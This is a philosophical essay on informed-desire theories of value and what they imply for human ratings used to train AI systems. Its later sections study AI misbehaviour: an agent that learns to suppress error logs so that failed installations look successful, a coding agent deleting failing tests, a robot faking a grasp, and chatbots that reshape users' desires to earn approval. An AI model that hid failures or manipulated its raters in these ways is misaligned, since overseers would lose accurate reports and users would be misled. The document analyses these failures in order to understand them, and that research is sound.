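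Sobel himself raised another difficulty in 1994, when he doubted that one person could take in everything a fully informed self would have to know. Some of it is knowledge of what experiences are like, and having one experience can make it impossible to learn what another would have been like without it. In his example, someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what kissing a particular person would have been like as a first kiss. An informed self that lived through the possibilities in turn would bring its memories of the earlier ones to each new one. If it forgot each before starting the next, it would have verdicts from different states of mind and no obvious way of combining them.

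Connie Rosati raised related objections in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. She doubts that the informed self's judgements have any authority over the actual person, partly because people have ideals about what kind of person to be. Someone may enjoy flattery and still hope to become a person who takes criticism well. Rosati thinks we cannot properly deal with that hope if we identify them with their present motives and add information. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) replies that a personal ideal is one of a person's motives, so the informed self starts out with it. This seems right, and it lets us say that such a person errs when they reward flattery. But it doesn't tell us how much weight the ideal should carry against the enjoyment.

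The difficulty about experience is a bigger problem for theories of a whole life than for judgements of a chatbot's answer, because a rater can decide whether a program works without imagining every life they might have led. It still matters when raters judge advice about an experience that changes people, such as having a child or living with a serious illness. A rater who has had the experience knows something important that the others don't, but may no longer be able to see the decision the way someone who hasn't had it would.

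### Why a subjectivist may idealise at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why subjectivists, who hold that a person's desires make things good for that person, improve those desires before consulting them. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to charge a watch before reading it, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If showing noon made it noon, any reading would be correct, and there would be no reason to charge the watch. Similarly, improving desires seems to make sense only if the improved desires are better at detecting some value that was there already. Subjectivists could answer that a theory based on informed desires fits our judgements about particular cases better. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he considers it ad hoc to adopt the theory on that ground alone.

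Sobel answers that the informed self does have something to get right, namely what the options are like. A careful tester who wants to know which ice cream a person likes best has them clean their palate between flavours and varies the order, so that they respond to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used beforehand. The tester needn't have any opinion about which flavour the person should prefer. Sobel thinks a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, for the thing as the person imagines it rather than as it is. A rater who approves a coding agent's work, unaware that the agent deleted two failing tests, has in this sense approved the work as they imagine it.

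This is a good answer for ratings, and it also limits how far we may improve an evaluator. It justifies showing them the work and its consequences accurately, but it justifies making them calmer or kinder only if that would help them see the work as it is. It also doesn't require them to know every fact. Sobel points out that Williams asked only for the absence of false beliefs, and that the philosopher David Lewis asked only for accurate imagination.

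Enoch also argues that subjectivists should, by their own reasoning, start from actual desires. They want a person's good to engage the person rather than be an alien standard, and he thinks only actual desires can ensure this. Sobel finds this hard to believe. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the desires they would form on hearing the answer seemed alien.

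A more cautious subjectivist, Donald Hubin, gives authority only to a person's actual intrinsic desires and uses the facts to find out what would satisfy them. Hubin could say that the person who has never tasted pineapple has wanted pleasant tastes all along. Sobel allows that this approach may fit our judgements as well as informed desires do. Enoch demands a rationale here too, since Hubin counts some actual desires and ignores others. A decent rationale is that a rational person gives up a derived desire on learning that it doesn't serve the desire it derives from, so ranking the intrinsic desire higher follows the person's own practice.

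Hubin's approach gives a developer most of what they could want from the informed-desire view. It fills gaps in the evaluator's information and corrects false beliefs, but leaves the evaluator's intrinsic desires as they are. Disagreement remains about cases in which information would change those desires too. Enoch has not withdrawn his challenge to the idealisers, as the title of his reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, shows.

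### Different routes to different desires

Full information might change a person's tastes, whereas local advice about restaurants leaves a visitor's tastes much the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has some sympathy with the informed-desire view, worries that the same person could end up with different desires depending on how they were informed. He imagines an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, although the novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic. The altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards he would say it had opened his eyes. It isn't clear whether his fully informed self is supposed to have read it.

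We could use the altruist's present attitudes to decide which reading counts, but people are often torn about that too. Using his informed attitudes instead would be circular, because we need to know how to inform him before we can consult them. Requiring the informed self to approve of the process that produced it doesn't help much, because almost any process that changes a person thoroughly enough will meet that requirement.

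Railton saw part of this problem. He suggests that we could reach the informed self through a series of small changes in belief, each with a fairly definite effect on desire, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. He concedes that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if".

For many ratings, the order in which evaluators learn the facts doesn't matter. The people who approved the robot hand's fake grasp would withdraw their approval whenever they learned that the hand was empty, and any sensible way of informing them would include that fact. When different orders lead to different verdicts, we can say that some possible informed selves would object to the rating and others wouldn't, but there is no single rating that an informed evaluator would give. Carlsmith considers tolerating some vagueness of this sort, since many useful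 words have unclear cases.

### Five minutes, the full record and a year of training

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their lower back has hurt for two weeks. One reply advises them to keep moving and take an ordinary painkiller, since the pain will probably pass. The other urges them to get a scan this week. A rater with no medical training has five minutes to compare the replies, and sees only them and the message. She puts the chance of a dangerous cause at 1%, which in this invented example is accurate for people who send such messages. She values catching a dangerous cause early at 30, and sparing someone the worry and bother of a scan at 1. The expected benefit of the scan is $0.01 \times 30 = 0.3$, which is less than 1, so she prefers the reassuring reply.

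She then gets the full record. Earlier in the conversation, the person mentioned being treated for breast cancer four years ago, and a note explains that this cancer can return in the spine. The chance of a dangerous cause is now 10%, which makes the scan worth 3, so she switches to the other reply. Her rating has changed, but what she wants has not, since she still values catching a dangerous cause early at 30 and freedom from worry at 1. Her first rating would have passed the correction test as a calibrated guess, but on the informed-desire view it was an error, though a blameless one.

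A year of medical training changes her in several ways. She learns that scans of painful backs often show harmless wear, which can lead to unnecessary treatment. She had counted only the worry and the bother of a scan, so she raises the weight she gives its downsides from 1 to 2. She is now surer of the reassuring reply for people with no history of cancer, but she still prefers the scan for the person in the record, by 3 to 2. She would have made the same adjustment if somebody had told her about the harmless wear on her first day, so this part of her training still corrects her errors.

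But suppose she spends most of the year on a cancer ward, among patients whose doctors had told them not to worry. By the end she values an early catch at 300. Even at a 1% chance, the scan is now worth 3 against a cost of 2, so she would send everyone with a sore back for one. Sobel could call this a correction too, because she used to have only a faint idea of what a late diagnosis is like and now has an accurate one.

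That is partly right, but she has not learned on the ward what it is like to have a needless back operation. A year in a clinic for people recovering from those operations might have left the 30 unchanged and made her count a scan as worse. To forecast the results of both replies accurately, she would need to see both kinds of patient. If her values still depended on which kind she met first, her original desires would not determine which set of values was right, and we would have begun to replace her with a different rater.

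Some of what happens in the year gives her no information about the replies. She may stop being moved by patients' fear because she sees it every day, or she may pick up her colleagues' taste for brisk answers. These changes would alter her ratings without revealing any error in the old ones. She may also have permanently lost the ability to read a reply as a frightened newcomer would. We can ask, as Railton would, which reply she would want if she were back in that position, but she will have to answer from memory.

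A developer may still have an excellent reason to prefer the trained rater, such as better outcomes for patients who follow the advice she approves. That reason depends on what the patients and the developer want, and it doesn't show that the untrained rater was mistaken about anything. To find out how much of the disagreement was error, the developer could give the facts taught in the course to raters who have never worked on a ward and see which ratings change.

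## Rival views on which there is no settled desire, or ends can themselves be wrong

Both the correction test and the informed-desire view compare a rating with something the evaluator wants, so the evaluator has to want something fairly definite. Suppose an evaluator prefers a cautious answer in the morning and a bold one in the afternoon, and knows the same facts both times. We can't say which preference the rating should have matched. Some critics think human desire is usually like this, so there is no settled desire for many ratings to misreport. Other critics think Humeans recognize too few kinds of error. In their view, people can want the wrong things, or fail to pursue what they want, even when all their beliefs are true.

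### Whether there is a desire to misreport

Behavioural economists often explain inconsistent choices by supposing that people have true preferences and sometimes fail to act on them. Sugden (2021) concludes in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences* that Hume's theory of the mind has no room for this idea.

For Hume, a desire is a feeling that comes and goes as the mind moves by association from one idea or feeling to another, for example between things that are alike or close together. A beautifully laid table makes the food on it more appetising, and people grow fonder of things once they own them. Most of these associations involve no false belief. Sugden imagines enjoying a mild English summer day, reading about extreme heat in southern Europe, remembering that he was born in England, and feeling proud of the English climate. The pride is rather silly,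 but everything he believes is true. A rater who likes an answer better because it is neatly laid out, or because it comes after a terrible one, may also be influenced by association without believing anything false.

Hume did allow people to call an action unreasonable, loosely speaking, when it rests on a false belief. Sugden considers whether this rescues the idea of a mistaken preference and finds two difficulties. False beliefs account for only a small part of how circumstances sway people's desires, and it is often unclear whether a false belief was responsible. His example is a man who drinks a little more than the official limits, knowing there is some risk but not the figures. After another regular at his pub dies of liver disease, he drinks less for a while. Then the memory fades and he goes back to his old habits, still without learning any figures. Sugden sees no way of saying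 which level of drinking came from a false belief, because the man only ever had a sense of danger that grew and then faded. A rater who has just read about a patient harmed by a chatbot's advice might likewise mark down confident medical answers for a week.

The drinker is a hard case because risk is a matter of degree and he never puts a number on it. Some beliefs are easier to identify. The people who approved the robot hand's fake grasp believed the hand was holding the ball, and that belief was false however vividly or faintly they held it.

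Sugden's other examples are more troublesome. He supposes that he normally prefers tea at breakfast, but one morning the smell of someone else's coffee brings back a happy memory and he drinks coffee instead. He still generally prefers tea, but that morning he wanted coffee, and he doesn't think this desire needed correcting. The standard choice rule for training would nevertheless treat the coffee as a slip, because it gives each episode a single value and counts any departure from it as noise.

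Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, direct a related criticism at economists who try to reconstruct what people would choose if they reasoned perfectly. They describe an experiment in which researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for, and asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was \$7.12 for the sellers and \$3.12 for the choosers. Being told the mug is already yours hardly seems a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But we can't tell from this whether the sellers' figure is too high or the choosers' figure is too low.

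The economists' usual remedy is to ask what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues think this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has given a psychological explanation of how such an agent would work. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter depending on which is at the front. SuperReasoner is Joe without his limits of attention, information, intellect and willpower, so he knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still have no way of deciding how much health is worth how much enjoyment, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is at the front. If he follows it, he breaks no principle of good reasoning. So Joe's choice could still depend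 on the display even without any of his limitations.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends correcting preferences without assuming the inner agent. It appeals instead to structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but it doesn't obviously settle Joe's case, because he would be equally consistent whether he always took the fruit or always took the cake.

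The criticism is a bigger problem for Harsanyi's version of the informed-desire view than for the correction test. SuperReasoner has all the information and care that Harsanyi required, but may still have no true preference between fruit and cake. The correction test applies to one rating at a time, so it doesn't require the rater to have a ranking of everything.

Infante and colleagues also accept that some choices are mistakes. For example, energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It seems safe to assume that everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity, and we can tell from the bills who did. No similar evidence can settle whether Joe should have taken the cake.

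### Being plainly wrong about what will happen

Charlie Steiner reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Goodhart*, the last post of a series about Goodhart's law and AI. Steiner denies that humans have a single set of true values, whereas the usual explanation of the law assumes that they do and that an AI's copy can diverge from it. A person is a physical system, and anyone who wants to find preferences in it must first choose how to model it. Several models may fit everything the person has done and still disagree about what they would want in an unfamiliar situation. Steiner thinks that all of these models can be acceptable, and that we should stop asking which one is right.

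His concession is limited. In the same post he says that the familiar examples of Goodhart's law are mostly cases where people are "straightforwardly wrong" about what optimising the proxy will lead to, and that we can handle these well by assuming that people have true values. One of his examples is a trainer who rewards dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring, and so teaches them to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. We can know that the trainer wanted a clean pool without a theory of their deepest values. Another of his examples is the robot hand.

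Given this concession, the Humean's correction test doesn't need a single true account of what a rater wants, as long as all reasonable accounts agree on which answer is better once the false belief is corrected. Suppose that the earlier rater, who valued correctness at 3 and fluency at 1, also gives a bonus of 0.5 to whichever answer they read first. Once they learn that the fluent answer is wrong, the clumsy one leads by 3 to 1 before the bonus is added. The bonus is too small to close that gap, so the rating was an error even though the rater's preferences shift slightly with reading order.

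When the differences are smaller, whether a rating counts as an error can depend on which answer the rater reads first. Suppose another rater wrongly believes that answer A cites a source, which she would value at 0.6, but otherwise prefers answer B by 0.3. She reads A first and chooses it. If we correct her belief and show her A first again, the extra 0.5 for being read first still puts A ahead by 0.2. If we show her B first, B wins by 0.8. None of her desires favors one order over the other, so there is no fact about whether her original rating was an error. A Humean can accept this and still say whether a rating was an error in the clear cases.

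The concession doesn't help where raters had no settled preference to begin with. If their choices between two kinds of answer depend entirely on which kind they read first, the reward model will learn a preference that nobody has, just as it does from hurried raters who always pick the answer on the left.

Steiner is discussing the examples people have collected so far, and in most of them somebody could easily recognise the outcome they wanted, such as a clean pool or a grasped ball. But people may have no settled view about a kind of companionship that didn't exist ten years ago, or about how much of a court's work a machine should do. Steiner worries about AI systems that push the world into situations where it no longer makes sense to describe humans as having preferences. In such a situation, a rating might still rest on a false belief, but correcting the belief might not reveal anything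 definite that the rater wanted instead.

### Knowing what to check and not checking it

Christine Korsgaard thinks the Humean leaves out true irrationality, in which people violate a principle of practical reason by their own lights. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) contrasts this with the mistake of a woman who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, believing it to be vodka, a case much like Williams's gin and petrol. Her example of true irrationality comes from an earlier article, which Sinhababu (2011) quotes at length in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*. Howard, a man in his thirties, must have a course of injections now if he is to live past fifty, but he refuses because he has a horror of injections. He has made no miscalculation, and he agrees that a long and happy life is worth more than avoiding the needle.

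Korsgaard argues that Hume can't find fault with Howard. As she reads him, Hume identifies a person's end with what they want most, and judges that by what they do. Howard's refusal of the injections would then show that he preferred to avoid them, and refusing was the right means to that end. On this view, nobody could ever fail to take the known means to their ends, and Korsgaard thinks that a principle nobody can violate gives no guidance. Someone who told you that you ought to see a dentist would only be predicting that you would go if you understood what a visit would do for you.

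Raters can be like Howard. Suppose Ines wants to give the right verdict on a program, and knows she has to run it to find out whether it works. At ten to six she approves it without running it. Unlike the rater who cares only about pay, she wants the verdict to be right. She also has no false belief, since she knows she is guessing.

Sinhababu replies on Hume's behalf that we can measure the strength of a desire in two ways. One is its lasting strength, which it has even when the person is asleep. The other is the force with which it pushes them at the moment of action, which grows when they see or imagine the thing vividly. What someone does depends on the momentary force, but Sinhababu proposes that what it is rational for them to do depends on the lasting strength, so they may not do what is rational.

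Suppose running the program would raise Ines's chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 95%, and she values a correct verdict at 10. The check is then worth $0.35 \times 10 = 3.5$ to her. If her lasting dislike of the tedium has a strength of only 2, then by her own desires she should run the program. But at ten to six the tedium is immediate, and the person who will use the program is far away. Her dislike now motivates her with a force of 5, and she goes home. Sinhababu can call this irrational without saying that she wanted the wrong thing.

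Hume himself held that nearby things move us more, and he noticed the effect on choices about money. In Sugden's example, he might regard £102 tomorrow as worth the same as £100 today, but if both payments were a year away, he would want hardly anything extra for waiting one more day. He would therefore turn down £101 tomorrow in favour of £100 today, but choose the £101 if he were deciding a year ahead. Hume describes the switch as a weakness that people regret. Sugden thinks Hume isn't entitled to say this, because on Hume's own theory the person has changed their will rather than failed to follow it. Sugden would presumably say that Ines wanted a correct verdict at nine in the morning, but by ten to six she wanted to go home.

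Sinhababu has a better case when people take sides among their own desires. He describes a smoker who is trying to quit and avoids smoky places because he knows the smell will strengthen his desire for a cigarette. If Ines does her code reviews in the morning because she knows she gets impatient by six, she too is guarding against that impatience. Sugden could answer that this only shows what she wants in the morning. But if she is ashamed of the impatience while she feels it, she has both attitudes at once, and we don't have to decide whether her morning or evening attitude counts. If she never minds it, Sugden's description seems more accurate.

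Korsgaard (1997) goes further, arguing in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that nobody can be required to take the means to their ends unless there are also norms that direct them to have certain ends. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, likewise sees no genuine requirement to take the means to something one merely happens to desire. If they are right, Ines is at fault only because she ought to pursue a correct verdict or has committed herself to pursuing one, and merely wanting one isn't enough.

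*Against All Reason?* suggests a way for the Humean to resist. It denies that there is any general rule of reason about means and ends, and proposes that each desire creates its own requirement to pursue the means to its object. Ines's desire for a correct verdict then requires her to run the program, and her desire to be at home requires her to leave. We can then say that she failed to do something one of her desires required, but not which desire she should have acted on.

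The correction test faces a similar problem, because it adds up how much a rater values each feature of an answer. Korsgaard argues that preferring the greatest total satisfaction to the satisfaction of some particular desire is already a view about what is good, and that we can't reach this view by reasoning about means. A Humean can answer that the sum only describes how the rater would choose with true beliefs, and isn't an instruction to maximise anything. Korsgaard would say that this makes the test a prediction and not a recommendation. The test is still useful, since a developer needs such a prediction to find faulty ratings, but it can't show on its own why Ines should have stayed.

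Ines's case also needs a different remedy. Telling the woman with the vinegar what is in her glass solves her problem, but Ines already has all the information we could give her. A developer would do better to run the program automatically and show Ines the result, or to give her a shorter shift.

### Reasons that don't come from desires

The philosopher Derek Parfit held that people can have reasons to want things whether or not they want them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagines a man who cares about his future pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday. *On What Matters* (2011) gives a simpler example, in which someone has thought carefully about a future period of agony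 and has no desire to avoid it, and the agony wouldn't frustrate any of their other desires. If all reasons come from present desires, this person has no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit thinks that they obviously do, because of what agony is like.

One Humean reply is to accept the conclusion. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that if we imagine the man with the odd attitude to Tuesdays in enough detail, he seems very strange but not mistaken. Another reply is that the man will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes, and a Humean can count that desire too. This seems to me the more natural reply for a Humean, but it lets later desires overrule present ones, so the Humean has to explain when they may.

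Parfit's examples matter less for ratings than they might seem to, because raters often judge on someone else's behalf. Suppose a rater who doesn't care about anyone's pain on Tuesdays is asked which of two treatment plans is better for a patient, and picks the one with agony on a Tuesday. The patient wants to avoid agony on every day, so a Humean can say the rater's answer is false.

Cases in which people judge for themselves are harder. A man of twenty-five may know exactly what his diet will do to his heart by sixty, not care, and reward a chatbot for planning more meals of the same kind. Parfit could say that he is wrong not to care. The Humean has to say either that the man has made no error or that the desires he will have at sixty already count.

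A developer who sides with Parfit still has to find out which ends are worth having, mostly by asking people. Parfit's argument is most convincing about agony, which nearly everyone already wants to avoid, so a Humean developer would train the same model. Where people disagree about ends, some people may be mistaken on Parfit's view, but the developer can't tell from the ratings which ones are.

### Standards for a role

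In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should judge an AI system by norms that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. This standard depends neither on one evaluator's desires nor on a list of correct ends. They point out that the usual theory of rational choice gives no criteria for which preferences are acceptable. They also argue that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. A rating might therefore be a poor record of those values.

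On this proposal, a user who rewards a chatbot for agreeing that antibiotics will cure a cold has rewarded bad assistance. A good assistant wouldn't have confirmed the false belief, whether the user cared more about getting well or about being agreed with. The proposal also changes what a developer should ask. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that current methods confuse people's judgements about a particular norm with their overall preferences. A rater asked which reply is more honest may simply pick the one they like, and their answer can then be false even if they are happy with that reply.

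Hume could agree with some of this. Sugden explains that Hume thought people settle on shared points of view so that they can talk to each other about beauty and character. A face gives less pleasure from twenty paces away, but we don't call it less beautiful, because we correct for the distance. Judgements made from the shared point of view can be right or wrong. Similarly, a community could settle on what makes a good medical assistant, and a rater could be wrong about whether a reply meets that standard. The Humean would add that the standard has authority because people want assistants of that kind.

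But such a standard need not change what anybody wants. Hume remarks that he may dislike a badly planned house and still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. A user may likewise admit that a good assistant would have contradicted them, and go on preferring the one that didn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can say that the assistant failed in its role, but the negotiated norm doesn't settle whether the user made any mistake in liking the assistant.

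### When the model changes what the evaluator wants

All of these views face a difficult test when the model itself alters the evaluator's desires. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem mathematically. In the standard theory, a single reward function scores everything that happens. They let the function change as the person changes, and they let the AI's actions affect it:

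$$R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the AI does, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation that results. The person's state of mind is $\theta$, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

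In their first worked example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original desires, and each later one scores +100 by his new desires. The total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third onwards. A system that maximises this total will therefore convert him if it has enough time. Other rules about which desires count give different results.

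| Desires that count | What the system does to Bob | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The ones he has at each moment | Converts him, if it has at least three steps | It gains by making him easier to please |
| The ones he has at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | It locks in whatever he wanted first |
| The ones he has at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step | His earlier objections count for nothing |
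| All the ones he could come to have, each of which must find the result no worse than inaction | Nothing | It may forbid nearly everything |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either encourages influence that people might not want or is too cautious to be much use. They think ordinary RLHF for language models resembles the rule that counts the desires people have at the end, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

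Bob is an imperfect test of the Humean view, because a conspiracy theorist presumably has false beliefs, which the Humean can correct. A second example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, is a better test. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. A system that served his original desires would make him a poet and keep him one, even though this would score −10 per step by the desires he would then have. If Derek knew all this in advance, there would be no false belief to correct at any stage, yet his earlier and later selves would still rate the assistant in opposite ways.

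The same thing could happen to someone who rates a chatbot every day. Suppose Maya likes to spend her evenings with friends. She starts talking to a chatbot that is patient and attentive and never tells her anything untrue. After six months she would rather talk to it than see her friends, and she gives it a thumbs-up every night. She knows how much she has changed and what caused it. Her ratings pass the correction test, since she has no false beliefs. More information wouldn't obviously change her ratings now, though it might have led her to stop using the chatbot in the first week.

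Parfit could say that friendship is worth more than this and that Maya now wants the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could say that a good assistant doesn't draw people away from their friends, so the chatbot failed in its role during the months it changed her, whatever she clicked. For Sugden, her desires in January and July are different, and neither is a mistaken version of the other.

A Humean can best reply by locating the error somewhere other than Maya's latest rating. If she would have objected in January to becoming someone who avoids her friends, the chatbot frustrated a desire she had then. People often have desires about how their own desires should change, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their mathematics expresses these only indirectly and would be better if it included them. Some of these desires may survive. If Maya still wishes in July that she wanted to see her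 friends, her thumbs-up conflicts with a desire she still has, and a Humean can weigh the two. The developer may also have a false belief about its own success, if it meant to serve Maya as she was when she signed up and takes July's ratings as evidence that it did.

This reply fails if Maya had no view about such changes in January and is wholly content in July. A Humean can mention what her friends want, but must accept that nothing has gone wrong by her own desires. Her case resembles that of a tutoring program that makes a bored pupil love mathematics. Like Maya, the pupil didn't ask for the change and is glad of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story behind an example, while keeping its mathematical structure the same, can make the influence seem welcome. Parfit can explain the difference directly, because on his view mathematics is worth loving and isolation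 isn't worth wanting. The Humean has to explain it by what most people want for themselves and for each other. If Maya doesn't share those desires, they explain why other people are worried about her but don't show that she has made a mistake.

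## What training rewards when the evaluator's desire is sound but the view is partial

Maya's case is difficult because the chatbot changed what she wanted. Training can also go wrong when an evaluator's desires don't change. Lang and colleagues study this with a mathematical model in which the AI system ought to maximise the evaluator's own return G, and only the evaluator's beliefs about what the system did can be wrong.

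### Choosing by what seems to have happened

The AI system in this model sees its whole situation, but the evaluator sees only a record of each episode, such as a log file, and different episodes can leave the same record. The evaluator therefore has a belief B, which gives each possible episode a probability in light of the record. The observed return is the average return of those episodes, weighted by their probabilities:

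$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{h} B(h \mid o)\, G(h).$$

Here $s$ is the episode that took place, $o$ is the record it left, and $h$ stands for each episode that the evaluator thinks might have left that record. Suppose the evaluator gives 80% probability to an episode worth 1 and 20% to an episode worth −9. The observed return is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-9) = -1$, whichever of the two happened.

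Evaluators then choose by the standard rule, except that observed returns take the place of returns:

$$P(s \succ s') = \sigma(\beta(G_{\text{obs}} - G'_{\text{obs}})).$$

A developer who overlooks the difference will fit the reward model as if evaluators had seen everything. The developer uses the usual calculation to infer differences in value from how often evaluators choose each option, but this recovers the observed return, up to a constant, which the developer mistakes for the return itself. Lang and colleagues write $J$ for a policy's average return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average observed return. They show that with unlimited comparisons, training selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$ if a given episode always leaves the same record. They extend their analysis to direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward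 model.

Goodhart's law doesn't specify what the ratings of the robot hand diverged from. In this model, ratings diverge from how well the actual events satisfy the evaluator's own desires.

### An installation that can fail quietly

In the main example, an agent has to install two pieces of software on someone's computer. It first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, which always succeeds. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which lets programs use the card for general computation. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability $p$. If the agent uses ordinary logging, the log shows either a success or an error. If it suppresses error messages, a success still appears in the log, but a failure does not.

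The evaluator values working drivers at 1 and a working copy of CUDA at another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts an extra $r$.

| What happens after the drivers | Return | What the log contains about CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | 1 | Nothing |
| CUDA installs | 11 | A success message |
| CUDA fails openly | −4 | An error message |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides it | −4 − r | Nothing |

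A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean either that the agent stopped or that it hid a failure. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a silent log. The observed return of a silent log is then

$$(1 - p_H) \times 1 + p_H \times (-4 - r) = 1 - p_H(5 + r).$$

If a rather trusting evaluator has $p_H = 0.2$, with $p = 0.5$ and $r = 5$, a silent log looks worth $1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1$. An open attempt is worth $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-4) = 3.5$ and looks worth the same, because the log shows everything that matters. An attempt with the errors hidden is worth $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-9) = 1$, but its failures look like any other silent log, so it looks worth $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 5$. Training therefore favors hiding the errors, and the evaluator gets 1 on average instead of 3.5.

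If the evaluator is suspicious and the installation is unlikely to work, with $p_H = 0.8$ and $p = 0.2$, a silent log looks worth $1 - 0.8 \times 10 = -7$. Stopping is the best action, since it is worth 1, but it always leaves a silent log and so looks worth −7. An open attempt is worth $0.2 \times 11 + 0.8 \times (-4) = -1$, both in fact and to the evaluator. Training therefore favors attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows the evaluator that the agent hid nothing.

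| Policy | Trusting evaluator: worth | Trusting evaluator: looks worth | Suspicious evaluator: worth | Suspicious evaluator: looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −1 | 1 | −7 |
| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 1 | 5 | −5 | −3.4 |

Hiding errors and logging them look the same to the evaluator when CUDA installs, so which one training favors depends on how a failure looks. An open failure looks worth −4. A silent log looks worth $1 - p_H(5 + r)$, where $p_H$ is the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log is silent. Hiding therefore looks better whenever $p_H$ is below $5/(5 + r)$, which is one half when $r = 5$. If the trusting evaluator had put that probability at 60%, a silent log would have looked worth −5 and the policy of hiding errors would have looked worth 3 overall. Training would then have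 picked the open attempt, which is the best policy when $p = 0.5$.

When the installation is unlikely to work, no such adjustment gets the agent to stop. Suppose the suspicious evaluator becomes completely trusting, so that $p_H = 0$. Stopping then looks worth 1, which is correct, but hiding looks worth $0.2 \times 11 + 0.8 \times 1 = 3$. A hidden attempt leaves a success message if the installation works and the same silent log as stopping if it fails, so it looks better than stopping at any fixed level of suspicion, as long as the installation might work. An evaluator with $p_H$ below one half gets hidden attempts, which are actually worth −5, and one with $p_H$ above one half gets open attempts, which are worth −1.

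Lang and colleagues also simulated the example with $p = 0.5$ and a program as the evaluator. As they varied $r$ and $p_H$, the trained policy switched between hiding and open logging exactly at the formula's threshold. This confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how suspicious real evaluators are.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which its observed return exceeds its return, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which its return exceeds its observed return, or zero if it doesn't. We write $\overline{E}^+$ for a policy's average overestimation error across its episodes and $\overline{E}^-$ for its average underestimation error.

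Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the reference policy, the evaluator overestimates it more and its average observed return is higher. A hidden failure is worth −9 but looks worth −1 to the trusting evaluator, an overestimate of 8. This happens in half of the episodes, so the average overestimate is 4, compared with zero for the open attempt.

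A policy shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates it less than they underestimate the reference policy, and its true average return is lower than the reference policy's. The suspicious evaluator underestimates stopping by 8 and doesn't underestimate the open attempt at all, but the open attempt is worth 2 less than stopping. Similarly, suppose a doctoral student has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could describe last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the meeting on what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the adviser better informed but waste most of the meeting.

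Deceptive inflation, like the robot's fake grasp, needs no intention to deceive, since the definition only compares averages.

If training would pick a policy that isn't truly best, then by the main theorem that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that training would not pick. The theorem assumes that evaluators follow the choice rule, that comparisons are unlimited, that the developer treats evaluators as if they saw everything, and that a given episode always leaves the same record.

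The proof is short. No episode can have both an overestimation error and an underestimation error, so subtracting the latter from the former always gives $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a policy's episodes gives

$$\overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^- = J_{\text{obs}} - J.$$

The policy that training picks looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower. The difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is therefore larger for the policy that training picks. Since this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, that policy must have either more overestimation or less underestimation. If it has more overestimation, it shows deceptive inflation, because it also looks better. If it has less underestimation, it shows overjustification, because it is also worse.

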